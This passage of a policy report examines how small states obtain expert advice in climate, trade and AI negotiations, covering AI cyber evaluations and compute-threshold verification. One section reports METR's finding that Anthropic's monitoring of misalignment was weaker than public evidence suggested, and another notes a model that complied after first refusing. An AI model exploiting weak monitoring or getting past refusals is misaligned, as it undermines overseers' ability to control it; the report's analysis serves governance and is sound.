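If the outcome on adaptation money had been 60, the largest possible distance would have been 60, so a country that wanted 90 would have been 30 away and scored 50. To get one figure per country, Weiler gave more weight to the issues on which the country had spoken most often over two years of talks. Small countries rarely spoke in their own name, so half of each weight came from the statements of the country's main coalition.

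Other things being equal, the largest economies had success scores more than 30 points higher than the smallest. The countries most vulnerable to climate change scored about 16 points higher than the least vulnerable. Each point by which a country's position differed from the average lowered its success score by almost a point. Friendly tactics, such as offering compromises, helped only on issues that took up more than about 70% of a country's statements, which was rare.

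The number of delegates made no detectable difference to a country's score. Weiler estimates that 20 extra people would have changed it by about 0.2 points, with a margin of roughly four points either way. Delegation size seemed to matter only when Weiler left out the size of the economy, so a big delegation was mostly a sign of a big economy. Headcounts can also mislead because, according to ecbi's *COP Delegation Size*, delegations with a president or prime minister are on average more than 50% larger.

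This is decent evidence against the idea that just sending more people wins concessions. It is much weaker evidence about the smallest states, because the smallest delegation in the sample had five members and the average had 43. It is also weak evidence about expertise, since a headcount does not distinguish treaty lawyers from protocol officers.

The islands ranked poorly even though they had more outside help than most. New Zealand came first with 95 points. Of the seven members of the alliance in the sample, Papua New Guinea scored highest with 50, Kiribati had 27, Micronesia 16 and Comoros 0. The United States scored 15, so these scores may be a poor measure of power.

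The formula can also give a country a lower score for asking for more, even when it gets more. For example, an island that asks for 60 on some scale and sees an outcome of 50 scores 80. If a good adviser had persuaded it to ask for 90 and the outcome had moved to 60, the text would have been better for the island, but its score would have fallen to 50. Weiler acknowledges that stated positions may be strategic and that luck can affect a score. Only one delegate was interviewed per country, though positions coded from written submissions matched the interviews fairly well on the three issues where Weiler could compare them.

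### Legal capacity and the duties other states impose

Trade disputes leave better records than climate talks, because a government either files a complaint or doesn't. Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009) surveyed WTO members about their ability to handle disputes and used the answers to build an index of legal capacity. They also interviewed more than three dozen representatives in Geneva. None of the common proxies for legal capacity correlated strongly with the index. If the same is true in climate talks, Weiler could have missed a real effect of expertise by relying on headcounts.

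*Does Legal Capacity Matter* (Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer, 2008) applied an index of legal capacity to 1,321 anti-dumping investigations that 17 WTO members opened between 1995 and 2005 against firms in 33 countries. Countries with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge these cases at the WTO, and their firms were less likely to face an investigation in the first place. The second result is more interesting for a small state. Companies that ask their government for protection may choose other targets if they expect a capable opponent to sue, so a country can benefit from good lawyers even if it never brings a case.

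This study is the best evidence that expertise changes what other governments do. But the researchers finished their survey around 2007, after the investigations, so countries that had fought many cases may have become capable by fighting them. The index also measures a government's overall capacity, so it cannot show whether a borrowed lawyer deters as well as one on the permanent staff. Bown and McCulloch's comparison of cases with and without the Geneva law centre bears more directly on borrowing, but it covers very few disputes.

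In an earlier study of WTO complaints, Guzman and Simmons tested two explanations of how poor countries choose whom to sue. Countries that fear retaliation should avoid powerful opponents, while countries short of lawyers and money should save their few complaints for rich countries, where winning is worth more. The data supported only the second explanation. This is encouraging for funders of legal aid, because donors can pay for lawyers much more easily than they can protect a country from retaliation. But the study covers a court-like system with fixed rules, and fear of retaliation may matter more in negotiations such as the 2025 shipping talks, where delegates faced American threats.

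### Asking delegates how they did

Several studies rely on negotiators' own judgement. *Legal Capacity and Dispute Settlement* (Busch, 2007) reports that 88% of delegations in the same WTO survey attributed the biggest members' advantage in disputes to legal capacity and 48% to market power; respondents could evidently name both. These are informed opinions, but officials who work on disputes may see their own shortage of staff more clearly than the pressure that kept a case from reaching them.

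The political scientist Diana Panke asked in *The Influence of Small States in the EU* what obstacles small states face and when their efforts succeed. She later concluded, from more than 100 interviews with policy-makers and a database of negotiating activity, that small states have to take part actively to shape EU decisions and have more influence when they rely on persuasion. However, EU members negotiate with the same partners almost daily, while a Pacific official who sees her counterparts twice a year has fewer chances to persuade them.

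Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2020, *Satisfied or not*) surveyed delegates across many international organisations about how satisfied they were with the results, and related the answers to features of the delegate, the country and the organisation. Satisfaction matters because a disappointed government may be slower to comply, but it is a poor measure of influence. Delegates who expected little may be satisfied with a poor result, and a good adviser may make a delegate less satisfied by helping her understand what she lost.

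In *Supporting climate negotiations*, Mylvaganam, Dodwell and colleagues (2013) reviewed 15 projects that supported negotiators, mostly in climate talks. They found no agreed definition of success, little evaluation, and no evidence that one kind of support worked better than another. They still concluded that such projects were generally heading in the right direction. The network that commissioned the review had funded six of the 15 projects.

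*Manoeuvring at the Margins*, the Commonwealth Secretariat's study of small states in trade talks, was harsher. Drawing on an online survey, interviews and country studies, its researchers judged that donors' programmes were performing poorly because they treated symptoms, such as too few staff, rather than causes. Small states seemed to do better when their president or cabinet took a close interest in trade and made demands on officials, and an outside adviser cannot easily supply that interest.

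### Who gets an adviser, and who gave way

Even a perfect measure of success would not explain why some states have advisers. Böhmelt (2012), in *A closer look at the information provision rationale*, tested the common assumption that governments put outsiders in their delegations because they need the information. He coded the members of climate delegations from 1995 to 2004 and found that about three quarters of the delegations included no one from an NGO, company or similar body.

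The estimated chance that a delegation included an outsider rose from about 16% for the weakest bureaucracies to 37% for the strongest, the opposite of what we would expect if need were the reason for including them. The chance was about 9% for members of the Alliance of Small Island States and 27% for other countries. Böhmelt suggests that weak governments may lack the means to find and pay outsiders, and that democracies may include them for the sake of appearances.

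This seems to contradict Klöck and Castro, who found that small island states and the LDCs relied on outsiders most. The two studies used different measures. One campaigner makes up 25% of a delegation of four, and two make up 4% of a delegation of 50, but both delegations count equally if the measure is whether they included any campaigners. Böhmelt also counted company representatives, and he lacked bureaucracy scores for more than a quarter of his cases, which probably included many of the smallest islands.

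States with advisers differ from states without them before the talks begin. Advisers also choose which states to help and which clauses to work on. One of the projects in the 2013 review set out to work with developing countries that "show the potential for leadership". This is a sensible use of money, but it makes the project look more effective than it is. An NGO with two lawyers will likewise prefer to work on a clause it might win. A simple comparison of states with and without advisers would therefore credit the adviser with success that the client or the clause would have had anyway.

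Consensus makes it hard to see who gave way. When Weiler's team asked a Canadian delegate which countries had succeeded at Cancún, the delegate replied that the agreement was "a perfectly fine balance of the views of all Parties" and that everyone should score near the middle. Diplomats have good reasons to answer this way, since a government that admits to losing has to explain itself at home.

The text of an agreement can also show a win for one side when the other has not given way. The United States scored zero on both finance issues because it wanted largely voluntary funding and the Cancún text promised $100 billion a year. But that promise bound developed countries as a group and set no American share, so the United States could still decide how much to pay.

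### Tracing drafts through a negotiation

None of these studies compares what delegations achieved with and without outside advisers. Historians have traced individual phrases for the 1991 insurance scheme. A better study would do the same for hundreds of phrases and include a fair comparison group.

A study could begin before the conference, with each participating ministry depositing a sealed, ranked list of what it wants. An advice service would then record every request, including those it turns down. Because such services usually have more requests than time, the service could draw lots between requests that seem equally urgent instead of picking the one more likely to succeed. It would also keep dated copies of its drafts.

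After the conference, coders who did not know which requests had won the draw would follow each phrase through the state's submission, the successive bracketed drafts and the final text. They would mark whether it survived, lost force (as when "shall" becomes "should") or disappeared. They would also search older documents for the same idea. In 2007, for instance, Tuvalu proposed extending a levy on one kind of carbon credit to two other kinds, and the alliance later took this up. But the alliance had already asked for the same thing in 2001, so the idea did not originate with Tuvalu's 2007 proposal.

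The sealed lists would help to detect capture. A phrase in the treaty is a success for the state if it matches the ministry's list, and for the adviser if it came from the adviser's draft and nobody at home had asked for it or later approved it. Several years later, researchers could check whether governments had changed any law, budget or practice because of the clause, which almost nobody does now.

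The sample needed to detect an effect of advice is manageable. If one proposed phrase in ten normally survives and advice doubles that to one in five, researchers would need about 200 phrases with advice and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would actually need more, because phrases from one delegation tend to succeed or fail together.

Such a study would face practical problems. Advice is confidential, so governments would have to agree to release the drafts after perhaps five years, and some would refuse. Island delegations share what they learn, so help for one reaches the others. Randomly assigning help by issue would suit them better than assigning it by country, though delegates can still reuse an argument from one issue in talks on another. Comparing drafts would also miss some of the most useful help, which never appears as wording. In 2015, for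 example, the Marshall Islands' advisers spent much of their effort working out which ministers would join a coalition.

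## Testing AI models: who could advise a delegation without a laboratory

Nobody can yet compare how states with and without advisers have fared in AI talks, because governments have negotiated few binding rules on AI. The main treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other states, none of them an African country or a small island developing state. The convention requires governments to assess risks to rights but sets no limit on AI models' capabilities.

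Most other talks produce statements. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states, first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the next meeting, in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must also hold consultations on "common understandings" for a UN review in September 2027. These understandings would not be binding.

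Switzerland will host an AI summit in June 2027, and Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency that year. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July 2026 with 29 signatories. The talks on autonomous weapons will continue for two more years. A foreign ministry with one official for all digital subjects already has more meetings than it can attend.

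Some governments want firmer rules. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent evaluation of advanced models before release, and 22 leaders backed it at launch (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). President Erdoğan of Turkey asked for a UN convention. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to a minister's written answer (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Many delegations may therefore first encounter AI evaluation in a text drafted by a rich country's specialists.

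### Why a rule on dangerous capabilities needs a test

Suppose a treaty banned the release of any AI model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Somebody would have to find out whether a particular model can do that. A model consists of billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training, and inspecting them does not settle the question. Even the developers learn what a model can do largely by trying it out, and an AI evaluation is an organised way of doing so. Governments could instead regulate the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure but a rougher guide to how dangerous a model is.

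The ban would mean little until the parties agreed on a test, who would run it and what score would count as a pass. A recent British test shows what each of these requires.

### A cyber test, step by step

Evaluators first choose tasks that stand in for the danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British science ministry, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that its earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberately planted way in. The work took five months. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This step needs skilled staff above all, and many small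 states have few security specialists.

Next, the evaluators try to get the model's best performance. A model that has an ability can still fail a test because it refused the request, lacked the right tools or ran out of time. OpenAI let AISI test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 with its cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers get a version with safeguards meant to block cyberattacks, and testing that version is useful but mostly measures the safeguards. Testers need the company's permission to work without them, which AISI had as a government body with an established relationship with the developers.

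Computing was cheap compared with specialist labor. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, and the fastest cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000, while four specialists paid an illustrative $10,000 a month each would cost $200,000 over the five months it took to prepare the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A statistician could tell a delegate that the true success rate could be somewhat below 100%, because a model that succeeds 78% of the time would manage 12 successes in a row about once in 20 tries. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. These points don't overturn the result, but a government that opposed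 the rule would raise them, and a delegation that supported it would need somebody who could answer them.

The last step is to compare the score with a threshold, and AISI used OpenAI's. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet this threshold. The result fits the second criterion better, because one simulated network is weak evidence about "many" real systems.

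Choosing a threshold takes legal and political judgement, and a delegation can do it without a laboratory. A country whose hospitals run old software may want a lower threshold than the company that sells the model. A small delegation could probably contribute most at this step, provided somebody it trusts has explained the first three.

### What outside reviewers can see

Another kind of evaluation relies on a company's internal records. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low (a misaligned model pursues aims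 that its developers did not intend). But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A delegate can read that conclusion but not the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. The veto seems to have done little harm here, but it would still worry a government that had to rely on the next review.

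The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder to check. The reviewers had wider access, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, and allowed METR to disclose that. A committee of the British parliament asked for the full text. Anthropic refused in a letter of 4 December because the material could help other developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Since even a parliamentary committee had to ask twice, an island's UN mission is unlikely to see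 the evidence at all.

The redactions matter for policy. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to "pace the frontier". The same month Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said he took such calls seriously but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". To judge whether a slowdown would be prudent or would only protect the leading companies, his officials would want the evidence that Anthropic removed.

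Even Britain's access depends on the companies' consent. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI. In early December the government still described AISI as testing the world's most capable models before their release and having strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic. A treaty could make such access obligatory, which is one reason for a state without a laboratory to want a treaty.

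### Where a delegation can turn

Most of the bodies that could help would explain other people's tests rather than run one on request.

| Source of help | Who pays | People from poorer states | Possible conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN secretariat, from existing budgets | Regional balance; at most two members of one nationality | Some members work for technology companies |
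| Global Dialogue | The UN and host governments | Every member state may attend | Companies attend too, with more staff |
| International AI Safety Report | The British government | Advisers nominated by Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and others | Britain has its own position in the talks |
| Network of national AI institutes | Each member government | Kenya was a founding member | Institutes serve their own governments and rely on companies for access |
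| Digital Forum of Small States | Mainly Singapore | Small states from every region | Singapore wants AI companies to invest there |
| Geneva advisory groups | Switzerland, the EU, foundations | Many of the diplomats they train | Funders choose the subjects |
| Universities testing open-weight models | Governments and research grants | Any university with the staff | Gifts of computing from technology companies |
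| AI companies | The companies | Few | The rules would apply to them |

The UN panel has 40 experts, whose three-year terms began in February 2026. It published a preliminary report in July and has started to issue short thematic briefs. It has to present its findings at every Dialogue, so delegates can question scientists whom no single company or government chose. But the panel does not test models, and the General Assembly asked it not to recommend policies. It can tell a delegation what researchers agree on, but the delegation must decide what to ask for.

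The International AI Safety Report does a similar job at greater length. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. It is a good place for a new delegate to start, though an annual report cannot cover a model released last month. No Pacific or Caribbean government nominated an adviser to the first edition.

The national institutes know most about running tests. Nine countries and the EU founded a network of these institutes in November 2024. Some members have more access to companies' models than others, and most of the work takes place in a few rich countries.

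Kenya, the network's only African founder, has still found a way to contribute. In 2025 the network compared how safely models behaved in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The Kiswahili tests required people who could judge the answers in that language. A delegation that speaks a language developers neglect can offer this kind of help in exchange for technical advice.

Singapore set up the Digital Forum of Small States in 2022 as part of a larger group of more than 100 small countries. Singapore and Rwanda published an AI policy guide for small states in 2024. The guide gives practical advice on domestic policy but would be little help to a delegate arguing over a test result. In a negotiation, the forum may be most useful because officials in it already know whom to call in Singapore, which has an institute that tests models.

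In Geneva, the Diplo Foundation, which Malta and Switzerland founded, has trained diplomats from developing countries in digital policy for more than twenty years. Its director, Jovan Kurbalija, co-chaired the Dialogue's session on building capacity with Senegal's digital minister, according to a United Nations transcript. The Simon Institute, also in Geneva, advises diplomats on AI with money from foundations, some of which worry most about catastrophic risks. Even if its advice is excellent, its funders, like Pew in the high seas talks, may influence which subjects get attention.

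Universities can test open-weight models without permission because the developers have published the trained parameters. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one run of about 100 million tokens (fragments of words) on an AISI network cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twelve runs would therefore cost about $550 with GLM-5.2 or $14 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Testers would hardly need special access either, since DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but complied when the evaluators tried again. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, though a university would still have to build or borrow a simulated network. The University of the South Pacific helped Pacific delegations with shipping research in a similar way.

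Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which limits what a university can learn by testing them. The open models in that comparison performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models had four months earlier, whereas the lag in 2025 was 6 to 10 months. But AISI warned that the comparison did not predict whether open models would match the larger jumps that came later, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview. A university test can show a delegation how an evaluation works and what publicly available models can do, but not what companies are about to release.

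The companies know their own models best and can answer fastest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September. A government could name a company's engineer as a delegate, as the Marshall Islands did with its ship registry's staff. It would be safer to send the same written question to two rival companies. A developer of closed models and a developer of open ones have opposite interests in many of the possible rules, so each has a reason to point out what the other left out.

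### How far earlier talks are a guide

Like the seabed mining consortia of the 1970s and the makers of the M85 bomblet, AI companies hold most of the data and have a stake in what it shows. The delegations facing them are still thinly staffed.

The earlier advisers, however, had other sources of evidence. The MIT group could estimate most of a mine's costs without the consortia's help, because ships, pipes and processing plants have known prices. Colin King's team could count unexploded bomblets in Lebanese fields. Outsiders cannot test a closed model before its release unless the developer agrees, and afterwards they can mostly test only the version with safeguards. Verifying warheads is a closer comparison. A company that fears losing secrets might accept an evaluation that, like the Princeton physicists' warhead test, discloses only a pass or a fail.

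AI test results also go out of date much sooner than medical evidence. Surgeons' findings on mine injuries from 1991 were still good evidence at Oslo in 1997. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had beaten Zero Energy. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because the tasks were too easy. Governments took eight years to agree on the high seas treaty after they decided to negotiate one. If talks on an AI treaty took that long, any test that delegates wrote into it at the start would probably be useless by the end.

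Delegates could instead agree on who runs the tests, who gets access to the models and how the parties change the threshold later. Members of the International Seabed Authority are similarly arguing about how to revise mining payments. Drafting such a clause requires a treaty lawyer more than a machine-learning engineer, and small states have long borrowed lawyers. But the lawyer would still need technical advice, since a clause that gives testers "access" without mentioning safeguards could leave them testing the public version.

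### What governments in Africa, Asia and small states ask for

Few of the leaders who spoke at the UN in September asked for help with evaluations. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, wanted "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made the same demand for Africa and tied it to the continent's minerals. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed a proposed capacity-building fund. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

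Nigeria objected to starting from the risks. Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," though he acknowledged that AI could be used to wage war. India stressed each country's right to develop its own models. An adviser who assumed that every developing country wanted strict testing would misread several of them.

The first Dialogue produced similar requests. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the chairs' summary recorded calls for more computing power, data, skills and institutional capacity. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes the summary's phrase "capacity, not access alone". Using a foreign chatbot is a form of access, while being able to judge one is closer to capacity. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026),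 two researchers at Digital Futures Lab in India, call the Dialogue a "rare opportunity" at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. At a February event hosted by the Kenyan and South Korean ambassadors, participants wanted the UN to provide a shared evidence base (*Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026)).

The strongest public demand for common tests came from elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Dialogue for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them, according to a speaker in a United Nations transcript, and Finland and Norway led the September appeal. Outside advisers who persuaded small delegations to put evaluations first might push aside the computing and training that those governments had asked for. But the two aims overlap, because a university with computers and trained staff could do research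 in its own country's languages and also test the open-weight models its government is considering. Short speeches to the General Assembly are also a poor guide to what a ministry would request if offered a specialist for a year.

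## Compute limits: checking the numbers behind an AI treaty

Regulators who cannot easily test a model for danger can still ask how much computation went into training it. Engineers measure this compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training runs take more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Any delegation could calculate such a figure, but it would need one of the inputs from the developer.

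### Why the rules count operations

Training with more compute has generally produced more capable models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) recommends using compute as an indirect but practical measure of risk, partly because regulators can step in before a dangerous model exists. Developers reserve their chips well in advance, so they know roughly how large a run will be before it starts. A compute limit also doesn't affect most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out the largest runs, and only once or twice a year.

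The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and protect the model against cyberattack. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will cross the threshold, but can argue that its model is an exception. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

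The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the rules for the largest models kept their original timetable, according to National Law Review. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force in September, and it apparently had not changed by early December. The United States had a federal reporting rule at 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in a law that took effect in January 2026.

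No treaty sets a compute limit yet, and the people drafting one disagree widely about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper from a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, compares eight proposals. Four of them would ban training above a set level, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

The strictest proposal would also monitor training from 10²² FLOP, and computing clusters from about 16 H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit of computing power, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40% of capacity would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days but would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴. A university in a small state could therefore come under monitoring long before it could train anything the treaty would ban.

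### The estimate, and the input that decides it

The usual estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a model on 5,000 chips for 90 days.

| Input | Value | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,000 | The seller, or the cloud firm that rents them out |
| Operations per second per chip | 10¹⁵ | Anyone, from the manufacturer's data sheet |
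| Length of the run | 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds | The cloud firm, if the developer rents |
| Share of capacity used | 40% or 20% | Nobody, without the developer's logs |

The run totals about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization and about 0.8 × 10²⁵ at 20%. It crosses the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at about 26%.

Chips lose time waiting for data, and real training runs commonly use between 20% and 60% of capacity. A developer could plausibly report 20% or 60%, and an outsider would see the same number of chips running for the same 90 days either way.

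The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate training compute if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could thus honestly report 0.78 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a run that really took 1.01 × 10²⁵. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari found that all the jurisdictions studied relied on self-reported figures and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

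A delegation can also estimate compute a second way and compare the two results. For most language models, the total number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A treaty could require developers to report both estimates and explain any large gap. This would make careless underreporting easier to spot, although a developer determined to cheat could adjust both.

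### Who has the figures, and who estimates them

Chip makers know how many chips they sold and to whom, and cloud firms know who rents them and for how long. Developers know the rest. Some of the largest developers, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres, so there is no separate cloud firm to ask.

Outsiders have to estimate training compute, and the best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Its list, which stops around the middle of 2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that Epoch AI could not confidently rule out. Epoch AI uses formulas like the two above when a developer has published enough details. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from the model's test scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

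Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the true figure was 0.79 × 10²⁵, which wrongly placed the model above the European threshold. A delegation can use these estimates to judge roughly how many models a rule would cover, but they would be weak evidence for accusing a particular company.

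### Registers, reports and inspections

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a register in which owners would record the location of each of their AI chips, with an update after each sale. Few companies can make these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory.

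Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, 200 times as many as in the worked example.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sets out another proposal, in which cloud firms would report how much compute each customer uses and turn away unlicensed developers. It also describes inspections like those under the chemical weapons treaty, whose members can demand an inspection if they suspect another member of cheating. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, goes further by having inspectors verify chip use continuously at declared sites and requiring operators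 to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not confirm. Small states could ask for some of the inspectors' posts, which would give their governments a few citizens with direct knowledge of the subject.

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment stands out on satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100s uses coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. The 5,000 chips in the worked example would draw roughly five megawatts if they were H100s. A developer could therefore exceed the European threshold in a building that satellites might miss, without trying to hide it.

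Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether these checks are technically possible. They leave out the legal and commercial obstacles and how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

### Where the computers are

The United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, China 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%. The data run to March 2025 and cover only 10–20% of the world total, so these shares are rough. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, with almost none in Africa or South America.

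China is a distant second on at least one measure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. A country's share of computing capacity does not show who uses the computers, because customers in other countries can rent them.

A compute treaty without the United States would miss most of the computing it was meant to cover. The landmine ban similarly went ahead without the largest armies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU backs the Finnish and Norwegian call for an international body to monitor AI safety, but Washington opposes international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was looking to a global deal after the American midterm elections.

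### What a state without data centres could ask for

Some of the proposals would directly affect even such a state. Three of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict cloud access for countries that do not join. A university that rents chips abroad could lose access to them if its government stayed out. A delegation could therefore ask for guaranteed cloud access, or time on publicly funded computers, in return for signing.

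Large states would give up less by agreeing to safety requests. A government whose banks and hospitals are exposed to models trained elsewhere could ask for notice when a training run exceeds the compute threshold, for the test results, and for prompt warnings about accidents. Confidentiality would be the main obstacle.

Revenue would be the hardest to get. Developing countries in the seabed talks could invoke the common heritage of mankind, but data centres stand on national territory, so other states have no similar claim. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40% use takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A 1% levy on 30 such runs would raise about $42 million. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and 1% of that is almost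 $100 million. An adviser who made this comparison would tell her delegation to ask for a levy on all AI computing rather than on training runs. The governments that host the companies would probably resist either version.

### Could an open model work as it did for the seabed?

In the seabed talks, delegates could question the MIT mining model and change its assumptions. A similar model for compute would be simpler. Users could change the compute threshold, chip prices, running time and share of capacity used, and see how many developers the rule would cover and how much a levy would raise.

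Epoch AI offers an interactive tool that projects how many notable models will exceed a given compute threshold. It projects about 30 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A delegation told that a 10²⁶ threshold would affect only a few companies could use these projections to question how long that would remain true.

Delegates would have some reason to question Epoch AI as a source, as they had with MIT, because it has worked for AI companies. OpenAI, for example, paid for a set of mathematics problems that it uses to test models. But Epoch AI publishes its reasons for each estimate, and a university in Nairobi or Suva could make its own estimates, as the African Group did for seabed payments in 2018.

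An open model would help most with setting the compute limit and the levy. Delegations could not use it to check whether a particular developer had stayed below the limit. The MIT group did not have this problem because nobody was mining nodules commercially, but a compute treaty would have to cover real training runs from its first day.

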